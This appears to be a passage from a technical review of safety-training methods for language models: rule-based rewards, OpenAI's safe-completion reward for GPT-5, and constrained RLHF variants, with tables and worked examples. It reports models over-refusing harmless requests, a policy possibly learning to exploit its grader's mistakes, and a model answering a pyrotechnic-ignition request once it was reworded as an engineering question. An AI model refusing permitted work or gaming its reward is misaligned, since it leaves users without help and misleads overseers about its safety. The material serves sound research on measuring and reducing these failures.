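C ranked first under a sum of general safety and helpfulness scores, but the safety term here measures agreement with the behaviour policy. For this category, the policy calls for a short refusal and nothing else. A developer who preferred answers like C could move the question to another category or rewrite the rules for "ideal", then refit the weights. OpenAI later changed its approach more fundamentally by multiplying safety and helpfulness scores for GPT-5.

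### Results against human safety data

Mu and colleagues compared three models that were about the size of GPT-4 but trained on a much narrower range of data. The first learned only from helpfulness data. The second also learned from human safety data, for which experienced annotators rated four responses to each prompt on a scale of 1 to 7. The third used the helpfulness data, the synthetic responses and the rule-based term.

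For the human evaluation, members of the research team judged responses without knowing which model had written them. The prompts came from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The evaluators decided that a model should comply with 283 of the prompts and give a hard refusal to 70. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two rates beside it, so a model must do well on both to score highly.

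| Model | No disallowed content | No over-refusal | F1, human evaluation | F1, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 92.1 |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 91.1 |
| Rule-based | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 94.4 |

The rule-based model clearly beat the model trained on human safety data, which refused about 15 per cent of the requests it should have answered. The rule-based model also scored 1.3 points higher than the helpful-only model, but this lead is less certain because the standard errors are 0.7 and 0.8.

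The helpful-only model's safety rate is high partly because of how the test measures safety. Mu and colleagues define the rate as the share of responses without disallowed content, and they appear to count responses to harmless prompts. If all the disallowed content came from the 70 prompts that called for a refusal, the helpful-only model failed on about a third of them and the rule-based model on about one in seven.

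The automated F1 scores come from a separate set of 1,338 prompts: 588 for compliance, 565 for hard refusals and 185 for soft refusals. These scores partly overlap with the training signal because both are computed from the same propositions. The team used new prompts, left out the fitted weights and turned each probability into a yes or no, but a policy that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes could still score higher than it should.

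Mu and colleagues checked this on public data, using 198 harmless prompts from XSTest and 790 unsafe ones from WildChat, with five responses to each unsafe prompt. They evaluated the WildChat responses with three automated tools: the grader, OpenAI's moderation model and Meta's Llama Guard 2.

| Model | XSTest: no over-refusal | WildChat: safe by grader | Safe by moderation model | Safe by Llama Guard 2 |
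|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 99.5% | 69.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% |
| Human safety data | 95.5% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Rule-based | 99.5% | 96.0% | 95.9% | 95.2% |

The grader's figure for the rule-based model is close to those of the two outside tools, so there is little sign that the policy had learned to fool the grader. But the rule-based model's advantage is less clear here. An F1 score calculated from the first two columns would be 97.7 for the rule-based model and 97.6 for the model trained on human safety data. The rule-based model over-refused less, but it produced unsafe content about four times as often, as measured by the two outside tools. Which model is better depends on how much worse an unsafe answer is than a needless refusal, and F1 weights the two equally.

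The safety training had little effect on general ability, and all three models scored similarly on four standard benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the rule-based model scored 74.4 per cent and the helpful-only model 75.9.

### Fitted weights against hand-set ones

Mu and colleagues ran their ablations on a smaller policy, trained with about 0.5 per cent of the large model's computing power, but kept the grader and reward model large. The headings for safety and over-refusal seem to be swapped in most rows of the appendix's results, so the figures here follow the trends described in the text. "Ideal refusals" is the share of hard-refusal prompts that got a refusal in the desired style.

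| Training reward | No disallowed content | No over-refusal | Ideal refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model only | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Helpfulness model + fitted rules | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Helpfulness model + hand-set weights × 1 | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Helpfulness model + hand-set weights × 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Fitted rules only, on safety prompts | 94.1% | 91.3% | 74.4% |

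Both hand-set versions were safer than the fitted one but over-refused more. Their F1 scores were 93.1 and 92.9, against 94.1 for fitted weights, with standard errors of 0.8 or 0.9, so the advantage of fitting on that measure is too small to distinguish from noise. Unit weights had a much clearer effect on style, producing almost no ideal refusals. The hand-set versions also used only the five classes and dropped the individual propositions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the hinge loss.

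Removing the helpfulness score on safety-related prompts increased over-refusal slightly, from 6.3 to 8.7 per cent. Lee and colleagues found a larger drawback when they trained a Llama model without any helpfulness term. Another model picked its answers over the original model's in only 23 per cent of comparisons in one run and 34 per cent in the other. Adding a helpfulness term on harmless prompts raised these figures to 59 and 53 per cent. On harmful prompts, the reward still depended only on safety, so helpfulness couldn't make up for harm.

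Part of the improvement in OpenAI's experiment came from supervised fine-tuning. Training on the synthetic ideal responses, without the rule-based term, raised safety from 84.9 to 89.2 per cent and left over-refusal unchanged. Adding the term during reinforcement learning brought safety to 94.5 per cent. With the term but without fine-tuning on the synthetic responses, the policy scored 95.8 per cent on safety but refused 11.2 per cent of harmless requests.

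The mix of training prompts also affects the balance between safety and helpfulness. Raising the ratio of hard-refusal prompts to harmless ones made the policy safer but more prone to over-refusal, with no change to the formula. Soft refusals were poor at first because few prompts called for them. Increasing those prompts from about a quarter as many as the harmless prompts to roughly as many improved the style of soft refusals without harming the other safety measures.

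Other researchers still set such weights by hand. *SAVeR²* (2026) adds weighted scores for non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness to its main safety score, and its experiments compare several sets of weights. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) checks responses for ten kinds of harm. It gives −1 for an unsafe response, 1.25 for a safe one and 2.5 for one that is both safe and friendly, for instance by suggesting a legal alternative. Fixed values like these are less risky when the safety task has its own reward, as in that paper, because no separate helpfulness score can outweigh them.

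### The human-data model that refused everything

In these comparisons, the model trained on human safety data was the team's second attempt. Their first model got a perfect safety score but refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation.

The cause was an imbalance in the comparisons used to train its reward model. Prompts that called for a hard refusal supplied highly rated refusals, but only a third of the prompts that called for compliance included a poorly rated refusal among their four responses. For every 300 prompts of each kind, the training data would contain about 300 highly rated refusals and 100 poorly rated ones. The reward model learned to score refusals of harmless requests almost as highly as helpful answers, so the policy could easily earn reward by refusing. Safety data made up only about 1 per cent of the reward model's training data.

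The annotators had followed their instructions, which asked for varied responses but didn't say how often to include a refusal of a harmless request. To repair the data, the researchers replaced one of the weaker responses to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50, then retrained the reward model. The large model trained with the new reward model still over-refused on 15 per cent of harmless prompts in the human evaluation.

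Training a reward model on labels adds a step between the written rules and the reward. Even if annotators apply every rule correctly, the reward model can misjudge combinations of prompt and response that are rare in the data. The rule-based term avoids this step. When the policy refuses a harmless request during training, the grader detects the refusal and the term immediately lowers the reward. The term is also easier to correct. Improving the grading prompt changes every later score, while changing the labelling instructions may require new data, and a team may discover this only after reinforcement learning has finished.

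Adding the rule-based term could also reduce over-refusal when the existing reward model was too cautious. When Mu and colleagues added it to the corrected human-data reward model, over-refusal in the smaller policy fell from 24.7 to 8.3 per cent, but the share of safe responses also fell, from 99.3 to 96.2 per cent. With another reward model, trained on outdated safety data, over-refusal fell from 19.9 to 9.2 per cent and the share of safe responses rose from 96.8 to 97.9 per cent.

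These results don't show that human labels are inherently worse, because the synthetic data was designed to include good and bad responses for every prompt, and the human data initially lacked that balance. The rule-based method needed only 518 human-labelled responses, while the annotators rated thousands. When the human-data method was limited to the same number, the smaller policy over-refused on 28.5 per cent of harmless prompts. Mu and colleagues suggest that the reward model had too few examples to learn the boundary between prompts to refuse and prompts to answer, though different annotators had labelled the two sets.

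Other work has kept the reward model and tried to improve its labels. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) starts with a pool of 100 safety rules. For each pair of responses, it picks the five rules on which the two differ most, favouring rules relevant to the prompt, and prefers the response with the higher average score on those five. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these preferences had the highest safety score on the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025, ahead of more than 160 others. *ENCORE* (2025) keeps a separate score for each rule and uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to give the most reliable rules more weight. It also found that models with several scores generally beat those with one. However, RewardBench tests how well a reward model chooses between given responses, and OpenAI's problem became visible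 only after a policy had trained against the reward.

### Explicit rules and a large grader

The method depends on rules that a grader can check. It is easy to write such a rule for whether a response contains an apology, but not for what makes an essay good. For tasks like essay writing, Mu and colleagues suggest combining rules for specific requirements, such as avoiding slang, with human preferences for broader qualities, such as coherence. Their experiments covered only four areas of harm, and they left open how an organisation should decide what its content and behaviour policies require.

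The grader also has to be large. The table shows the grader's average accuracy on the propositions and the share of comparisons in which the total reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one.

| Grader | Computing power relative to largest | Accuracy on propositions | Error rate, hard refusals | Error rate, comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% | 5.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 0.9% | 17.3% |
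| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Small graders made many more errors than the large grader on prompts that call for compliance. Consistent with this, policies trained with small graders were about as safe as those trained with the large grader but refused harmless requests more often. Recognising an apology is easier than judging whether an answer is complete, so a weak grader rewards refusals more reliably than good answers.

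The fit can compensate for a grader's consistent mistakes more easily than for random ones. For example, the medium grader was right only 10 per cent of the time about whether a response added anything to a brief refusal, but the fit can still use its answers by giving them a weight with the opposite sign.

Clear instructions also make a grader more accurate. *SAVeR²* found that written scoring guidelines brought a language model's scores significantly closer to human ones. But Mu and colleagues warn that replacing human judgements with a model's reduces oversight and can amplify the model's biases. They recommend checking the rules for bias and combining them with human data.

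Adding a second automated judge gives only limited protection. Lee and colleagues found that safety classifiers and general language models missed many of the same harmful responses, including some that the study's main judge had confidently rated safe. Human annotators often disagreed about these responses, so the written rules may not settle whether some of them are harmful.

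## Safe-completion training (2025): multiplying safety by helpfulness

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with a reward that multiplied a safety score by a helpfulness score. DeepMind had multiplied scores to choose among Sparrow's finished replies rather than as a training reward. OpenAI's earlier Rule Based Rewards had treated refusal as the right response to whole categories of request, but the new method does not. It ranks the safe partial answer to the keyless-entry prompt first, the borderline answer second and the bare refusal third.

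### From judging the request to judging the answer

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the weakness of refusal training with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. They asked it for the electrical details needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. When the request read like an engineering exercise, o3 answered in full and recommended components, but when a request for the same details began with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen", it refused in one sentence. Refusal training teaches a model to infer the user's intent from the prompt, and a small change in wording can change that inference.

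Such requests are called dual-use because the information has both legitimate and harmful uses. They are common in biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be harmless but a detailed one could help an attacker. A model that can only comply or refuse must either risk helping an attacker or withhold information that has legitimate uses.

Safe-completion training evaluates the response instead. GPT-5 declined to give figures for the engineering version of the question. It referred the user to fireworks safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers or a circuit template without numbers. This answer is safer than o3's, though a licensed pyrotechnician would still have to find the figures elsewhere.

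OpenAI changed its content policy to match. The old policy on illicit behaviour required a refusal if the prompt sought, or came too close to seeking, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new policy, the test is whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier, for example through step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting or the disclosure of sensitive data. In one of the policy's examples, which is close to the keyless-entry prompt, the model may answer a question about car thieves' most effective strategies, but only with a broad overview of commonly known methods. The safe partial answer, C, fits that description.

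Under the new policy, the user's intent matters only when they clearly state a plan to cause harm. The model should then decline politely, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

### Three types of response and two scores

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning, based on an earlier OpenAI method called deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about the content policy before answering. A reasoning model receives a prompt together with the relevant policy and chooses one of three types of response:

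| Type | When the model should use it |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | The request is harmless |
| Safe completion | The content is restricted, but a general answer without operational detail is safe |
| Refusal with redirection | Even a partial answer would be unsafe, so the model briefly explains why and suggests alternatives |

A second model that also saw the policy filtered out unsafe answers. GPT-5 then learned to reproduce the remaining reasoning and answers from the prompt alone.

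During reinforcement learning, two reward models each take the prompt and the final response and output a score between 0 and 1. The safety score s is 1 for a response that fully complies with the policy and 0 for a severe or definite violation. Borderline responses and minor violations get values in between. Unlike the rule scores in Sparrow, s accounts for severity, although it also depends on how clear the violation is.

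The helpfulness score h can be high for either of two reasons. Direct helpfulness means doing what the user asked. Indirect helpfulness means serving the user's underlying goals and well-being in another way, through safe alternatives or a well-reasoned refusal. The reward is:

r = h · s

A refusal with good alternatives can thus earn a high reward, while a bare refusal earns little because its helpfulness score is low.

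### What a product prevents and what it still allows

Multiplying the scores gives a response with a safety score of 0 a reward of 0, however helpful it is, and ranks responses with a safety score of 1 by helpfulness alone. Adding the scores also ranks fully safe responses by helpfulness, but an unsafe response can still get a high reward. Suppose one response is a clear violation with h = 1 and s = 0, and another has h = 0.4 and s = 0.5. The violation gets the higher reward under the sum, 1.0 to 0.9, but the other response gets the higher reward under the product, 0.2 to 0.

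For the keyless-entry prompt, C receives a reward of 0.48, and B, the bare refusal, receives 0.095. If the safety model followed the new policy and gave C the maximum safety score, C's reward would rise to 0.60.

Between these extremes, extra helpfulness can still make up for lower safety. A response that is half as safe gets the same reward if it is twice as helpful. The table shows how helpful another response would have to be to match C's reward of 0.48:

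| Safety of the other response | Helpfulness needed to match C |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.48 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Below 0.48 | Impossible, since helpfulness can't exceed 1 |

The borderline answer, D, scores 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.40 for safety. It would rank above C if its safety score were above 0.60. The ranking therefore depends on how strictly the safety model scores an outline of a crime.

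The result also depends on which responses the model has learned to write. If the model produced only B and D, training would favour D, the borderline answer, because its reward of 0.32 is more than three times B's. Fine-tuning on safe completions reduces this risk by teaching the model to write responses like C before reinforcement learning starts. Credit for indirect helpfulness also reduces it, since a refusal with useful advice, scoring h = 0.45 and s = 0.95, would earn 0.43, more than D.

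Yuan and colleagues describe the method as maximising helpfulness within safety constraints. However, Safe RLHF set a limit on average cost, while this formula sets no limit on the safety score. A severe violation reduces the reward to zero, and a milder one only lowers it.

The product also cannot go below zero, so a dangerous answer scores no lower than a useless one. Training that maximises the average reward can therefore favour a style that sometimes commits severe violations. Suppose a cautious style always scores 0.80, while a bolder one scores 0.95 when it is safe and 0 when it commits a severe violation. The bolder style has the higher average as long as fewer than about 16 per cent of its responses are violations. A weighted sum could penalise severe violations much more heavily by giving them a large negative score, and a constraint could limit their rate if the constrained score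 measured them directly.

### Comparisons with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. In the controlled one, they trained two models with a setup similar to that of o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. The models had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and the same other training data, but one received refusal training and the other safe-completion training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. This comparison is more realistic but less controlled, because the models also differ in architecture, data and general ability.

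The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. About two thirds concerned illicit activity, and the rest involved hate, sexual content or sensitive information. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model classified the intent behind each prompt and judged whether each response broke the content policy. It rated safe responses for helpfulness from 1 to 4, with 1 for a bare refusal, 2 for safety education, 3 for a partial answer or useful alternatives and 4 for a full answer.

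The table shows the change from refusal training to safe-completion training:

| Intent | Safety, controlled | Helpfulness, controlled | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | 9 percentage points higher |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher | 10 percentage points higher |

GPT-5 Thinking was also more helpful than o3 for all three types of intent.

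The large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts partly reflects the rating scale. A model moves up a full point by replacing a bare refusal with one that explains the risks, even though the user still doesn't get what they asked for. The dual-use result is more informative because the controlled safe-completion model became safer without its safe responses becoming less helpful. However, on malicious prompts about illicit activity, it was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained model, though Yuan and colleagues say the additional failures were probably less severe.

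To check the automated judgements, OpenAI hired people to compare responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit activity. Three to five reviewers judged each pair, without seeing the company's content policy or knowing which model had written which response.

| Model | Judged safe | Average safety (0–3) | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 2.51 | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completion training | 90% | 2.57 | 53% |
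| o3 | 85% | 2.46 | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 2.59 | 56% |

The reviewers judged the two responses equally helpful in the remaining cases. When they weighed safety and helpfulness together, they also preferred the safe-completion models. The differences in average safety were statistically significant but small, and reviewers still considered about one in ten responses from the better models unsafe. The improvement was larger for clearly unsafe responses. Safe-completion training reduced their share by a third in the controlled comparison, and GPT-5 Thinking had half as many as o3.

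The controlled comparison is good evidence for the whole method but not for multiplication in particular. Yuan and colleagues changed both the fine-tuning examples and the reward, so either could explain the gains. They didn't test a weighted sum of the same two scores, or reinforcement learning with the old reward after fine-tuning on the three types of response.

### Less severe failures

The formula should make failures milder as well as rarer, because a minor violation loses less reward than a severe one. Yuan and colleagues tested this by having a reasoning model, which didn't see the content policy, rate the harm in each response based on its severity and likelihood.

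Unsafe responses from safe-completion models were less often rated moderate or high in harm and more often low or negligible. The shift towards milder harm remained when the researchers counted severe failures as a share of all responses, so it was not simply the result of adding many mild failures to the same number of severe ones.

The researchers also tested the models on 620 prompts related to biological risk, including some that only sounded dangerous, which let them check for over-refusal. In the controlled comparison, the two models were equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on the four-point helpfulness scale. In the other comparison, GPT-5 Thinking was both safer and more helpful than o3. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses, 14.7 per cent were rated moderate or high in harm (11.0 per cent moderate and 3.7 per cent high), compared with 42.7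 per cent of o3's.

The equal safety in the controlled test suggests that the safety gap between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking doesn't come from the training method alone. Yuan and colleagues suggest that stronger models are better at learning to write safe completions. GPT-5 Thinking's other advantages over o3 could also explain part of the gap.

### How OpenAI's team compares it with earlier designs

Yuan and colleagues group Safe RLHF with other attempts to balance helpfulness and harmlessness through the training objective. They describe Rule Based Rewards as a way to turn a written policy into detailed feedback. They credit their own method with two advances, penalising violations according to severity and rewarding indirect help when a direct answer would break the policy. In its announcement, OpenAI presents safe completions as the next step after Rule Based Rewards, with "a deeper integration"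 of safety and helpfulness.

Neither advance requires multiplying safety by helpfulness. A weighted sum could include a severity score, and a constraint could be combined with a helpfulness model that credits good alternatives. The comparison models had refusal training, so the experiments don't show how safe-completion training performs against Safe RLHF or against Rule Based Rewards with a policy that allows partial answers.

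*ALTSTEER* takes a more conservative approach to the same problem. It keeps the boundary between requests a model should answer and those it should refuse, but makes the refusals more explanatory and constructive. If the keyless-entry prompt fell on the refusal side, the model could still give advice on protecting a car, but would not necessarily explain how the thefts work.

### OpenAI's models since GPT-5

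OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, says that all GPT-5 models use safe completions. Its results are more mixed than the research paper's. The faster, non-reasoning version, gpt-5-main, was significantly safer than its predecessor GPT-4o on requests about violent and non-violent wrongdoing. OpenAI credits safe completions for this improvement. But gpt-5-main was significantly less safe on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI reviewed the sexual-exploitation failures and judged them low in severity. Against known jailbreaks, gpt-5-main performed about as well as GPT-4o.

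It is less clear how OpenAI trains its newer models, since its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) doesn't mention safe completions in the section on training. The card reports that GPT-5.6 avoids disallowed content about as often as earlier reasoning models in most categories. OpenAI also had GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, write new final replies to past ChatGPT conversations. The estimated rate of disallowed sexual content was 0.07 per cent, up from 0.05 per cent for GPT-5.5, and the estimated rate of disallowed mental health responses was 0.02 per cent, down from 0.03 per cent.

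OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a chapter called "Safe Completions" and uses the "safe completion rate" as its main safety measure. According to OpenAI, Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 while refusing fewer harmless ones. The chapter also covers tests of agents, which judge the model's actions as well as its final response because an agent could do something harmful and then politely refuse.

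We can't tell from this measure's name whether OpenAI still multiplies the two scores. A response counts as a safe completion if it contains nothing that the policy disallows, so a bare refusal would pass. Neither the chapter nor the card's section on training describes the reward. According to the card, OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. Information about the user can therefore still affect which requests the model refuses, even if OpenAI also judges the response during training.

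SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on BioTIER, a set of benign, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts, for its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The model responded correctly to 99 per cent of safe prompts but refused only 66 per cent of high-risk ones, whereas the best systems refuse more than 90 per cent. SecureBio also found that, without the safeguards OpenAI adds around it, the model occasionally gave potentially hazardous information, such as an analysis of the pandemic potential of different viral mutations.

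The 66 per cent figure is hard to apply to safe-completion training. It covers the deployed system, including any external safeguards, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed which reward it used for this model. It also counts refusals, while safe-completion training allows some partial answers, so a general reply that doesn't help an attacker could lower the refusal rate without making the system more dangerous. The hazardous answers are clearer evidence of a problem, because a reward based on the safety of the output should discourage them however the user phrases the request.

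## Stricter and steadier constraints since 2024

Safe RLHF limits the policy's average cost, so the policy can meet the limit and still give many unsafe answers. It also depends on a multiplier that can swing during training and on a cost model whose errors can shift the limit. Since 2024, researchers have changed the constraint to address these weaknesses. Most of their experiments used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, so it isn't clear how well the improvements carry over to larger models.

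### Penalising each unsafe response

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls it "safety compensation" when safe responses offset unsafe ones in the average cost. In the paper's example, a policy's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, so the average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero.

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) counts every negative cost as zero before averaging. Leaving out the KL penalty, the problem becomes:

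minimise over policies, maximise over λ ≥ 0: −(average of h) + λ · (average of max(c, 0))

In the example, the costs become 0 and 5, which average 2.5. This average can be zero only if no response is unsafe. RePO therefore restores the per-response limit that Dai and colleagues had relaxed.

After each batch, λ rises in proportion to the average of max(c, 0). Since that average can't be negative, λ never falls, and Peng and colleagues cap it to keep it manageable. The policy update uses only the helpfulness advantage for safe responses, and the same combination of helpfulness and cost as Safe RLHF for unsafe ones.

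On the keyless-entry prompt, with the border between safe and unsafe at s = 0.5 as before, the two formulas favour these responses:

| λ | Safe RLHF: highest h − λ · c | RePO: highest h − λ · max(c, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A: full harmful answer | A: full harmful answer |
| 1 | C: safe partial answer | D: borderline answer |
| 3 | C: safe partial answer | C: safe partial answer |
| 5 | B: bare refusal | C: safe partial answer |

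RePO needs a larger weight λ to rule out D, because C no longer gets a higher score for being well inside the safe range. But the bare refusal (B) never scores highest, however large λ becomes, because neither B nor C incurs a penalty and C is more helpful.

RePO needs a larger weight λ when a violation is closer to the border. D has a cost of 0.10 and is 0.20 more helpful than C, so λ must exceed 2. If D's cost were 0.01, λ would have to exceed 20. If λ is capped, a policy can therefore keep giving slightly unsafe answers.

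Peng and colleagues first tested the diagnosis on a model whose average cost was already below the limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the average limit did not make it safer, but RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses. They then compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two models, using the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF for both training and testing. They also had GPT-4 judge responses to a different set of prompts, most of them from other safety datasets.

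| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness score | Average cost | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
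| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

For example, the Safe RLHF version of Llama 3.2-3B had an average cost almost 7 points below the limit, yet the cost model rated nearly a quarter of its responses unsafe. RePO cut that share to under a tenth without lowering the helpfulness score. Both methods trained against this cost model, so GPT-4's judgements are better evidence, and they show an even larger gain. But GPT-4 still considered more than a quarter of RePO's responses unsafe, so RePO falls well short of its goal of making every response safe. The comparison doesn't include a count of refusals of harmless requests.

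### Testing the limit on new prompts

A policy can stay within its safety limit on the training prompts but exceed it on new ones, and Safe RLHF adjusts λ using a moving average from training batches only. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) adds a statistical test that a model must pass before the developer accepts it.

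They set aside some of the prompts before training. After training, the model answers these m prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. The test then calculates an upper bound on the true average cost:

upper bound = average of c + t · (standard deviation of c) / √m

Here t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on δ, the failure rate the developer will accept. The procedure returns the model if the upper bound is within the limit. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model or collect more data.

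Suppose the limit is zero, δ is 0.1 and costs have a standard deviation of 10. The margin added to the measured average cost is 0.20 with 4,000 held-out prompts and 1.29 with 100. A model with a measured average of −0.5 would therefore pass with 4,000 prompts but fail with 100.

To make passing more likely, training uses a stricter constraint:

average of c + K · (standard deviation of c) ≤ limit

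K is larger than the margin in the final test because training checks the policy many times on the same data, which makes it easy to meet a limit by luck. Including the standard deviation also makes the constraint harder to meet for a policy with a few very unsafe responses than for one with the same average cost but less variation. However, responses that are far safer than average also raise the standard deviation, so the extra term lowers their reward.

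Chittepu and colleagues prove that the procedure returns a model that violates the limit with probability at most δ. The limit applies to an average, so with δ = 0.1 the guarantee doesn't mean that 90 per cent of responses are safe. It also doesn't mean that a model that passes the test has a 90 per cent chance of meeting the limit. If training always produced models slightly over the limit, the test would pass up to a tenth of them, and every model it passed would violate the limit.

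The proof also assumes that the held-out prompts are independent samples from the same distribution as the prompts users will send. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who looks for unusual wordings breaks this assumption. The other assumption, that the sample average follows a normal distribution, is reasonable for large samples.

The most important limit of the guarantee is that it covers the cost model's score, not actual harm. If the cost model rates a harmful answer as safe, the test counts it as safe, however many prompts the developer holds out. This is especially a concern here because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on rankings alone, without the terms that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF. When Dai and colleagues left out those terms, their cost model matched the safety labels little better than guessing. Even a statistically sound test of whether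 the average score is below zero is of limited use if zero has no clear meaning.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and δ = 0.1, every model passed the test, and none exceeded the limit on a large separate dataset. This is consistent with the promised failure rate, but because the test rejected no models, the trials don't show how well it catches violations. The models probably met the limit mainly because of the stricter training constraint. In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2-3B once with each method at each of five limits. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while the new method met all five.

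GPT-4 also compared the two versions of Llama 3.2-3B on 100 new prompts. It rated the new method's response more helpful in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30. For harmlessness, the split was 46 to 29, which is close to what chance could produce in a sample this small.

### When a fixed penalty is enough

In Safe RLHF, the developer has to choose a starting value and an update speed for λ. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the changing multiplier with a fixed weight that applies only while the policy is over its limit:

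maximise: average of h − λ · max(average of c − limit, 0)

Pandit and colleagues' method and RePO both take a maximum with zero, but at different stages. RePO sets the negative costs of individual responses to zero and then averages. Pandit and colleagues average first, so very safe responses still offset unsafe ones. They chose this order because they expected a limit on every response to make training brittle.

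A fixed penalty enforces the limit exactly if, for every policy that breaks the limit, the penalty is larger than the gain in helpfulness. Suppose a policy exceeds the limit by v and is more helpful than the best policy within the limit by g. Its penalty is λ · v, so the weight λ must be larger than g / v for every such policy. At least one policy must also meet the limit.

In the keyless-entry example, the best policy within a limit of zero on average cost gives D three quarters of the time and C one quarter, for a helpfulness of 0.75. Always giving D would add 0.05 of helpfulness but exceed the limit by 0.10, a ratio of 0.50. Always giving A would add 0.15 but exceed the limit by 0.45, a ratio of 0.33. No policy has a ratio higher than 0.50, so any fixed λ above 0.50 enforces the limit. Safe RLHF's multiplier would settle at 0.50 by itself.

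| Fixed λ | Best policy with an ordinary weighted sum, h − λ · c | Best policy with a penalty only above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | D | D |
| 1 | C | D 75%, C 25% |
| 10 | B | D 75%, C 25% |

Taking the maximum with zero makes it much safer to overestimate λ. In a weighted sum, too high a weight leads to bare refusals. With the rectified penalty, every weight above 0.50 gives the same best policy, because the penalty is zero once the policy meets its limit. That policy still gives the unsafe answer D three times out of four.

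Developers rarely know the required ratio in advance. Pandit and colleagues offer a cruder guarantee that depends only on the size of the helpfulness scores. Their theorem states that if the scores never exceed R in absolute value and λ is at least R / ε, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε. The reasoning is that violating the limit can raise helpfulness by no more than the full range of the scores. For scores between 0 and 1 and λ = 20, the excess is at most 0.05. But when scores can run from −R to R, the range is 2R, so λ has to be at least 2R / ε, twice what the theorem requires.

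The theorem describes the best possible policy, which PPO may not reach. Developers also still have to tune λ. Pandit and colleagues didn't calculate it from the theorem but tried several values and kept one that balanced safety and helpfulness well.

Pandit and colleagues also built a new cost model. In Safe RLHF's training loss, k responses to a prompt produce k safety labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so five responses produce five labels and ten comparisons. They argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels and make the model score the less safe of two harmless answers as unsafe. They trained their own model only to classify responses as safe or unsafe, using 2,500 labelled examples. In one comparison of the two models, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the reply advises calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model scores the reply as unsafe, apparently because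 of the words about lock-picking, while the new model scores it as safe.

Human evaluators compared the resulting policy with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts, some of them jailbreaks:

| Criterion | Certifiable Safe RLHF preferred | Safe RLHF preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 602 | 503 | 67 |
| Harmlessness | 677 | 455 | 40 |

The new cost model rated 106 of the new policy's responses to 120 new jailbreak prompts as safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. This comparison is less reliable than the human one because the cost model was trained on jailbreak examples and was also used to train the new policy.

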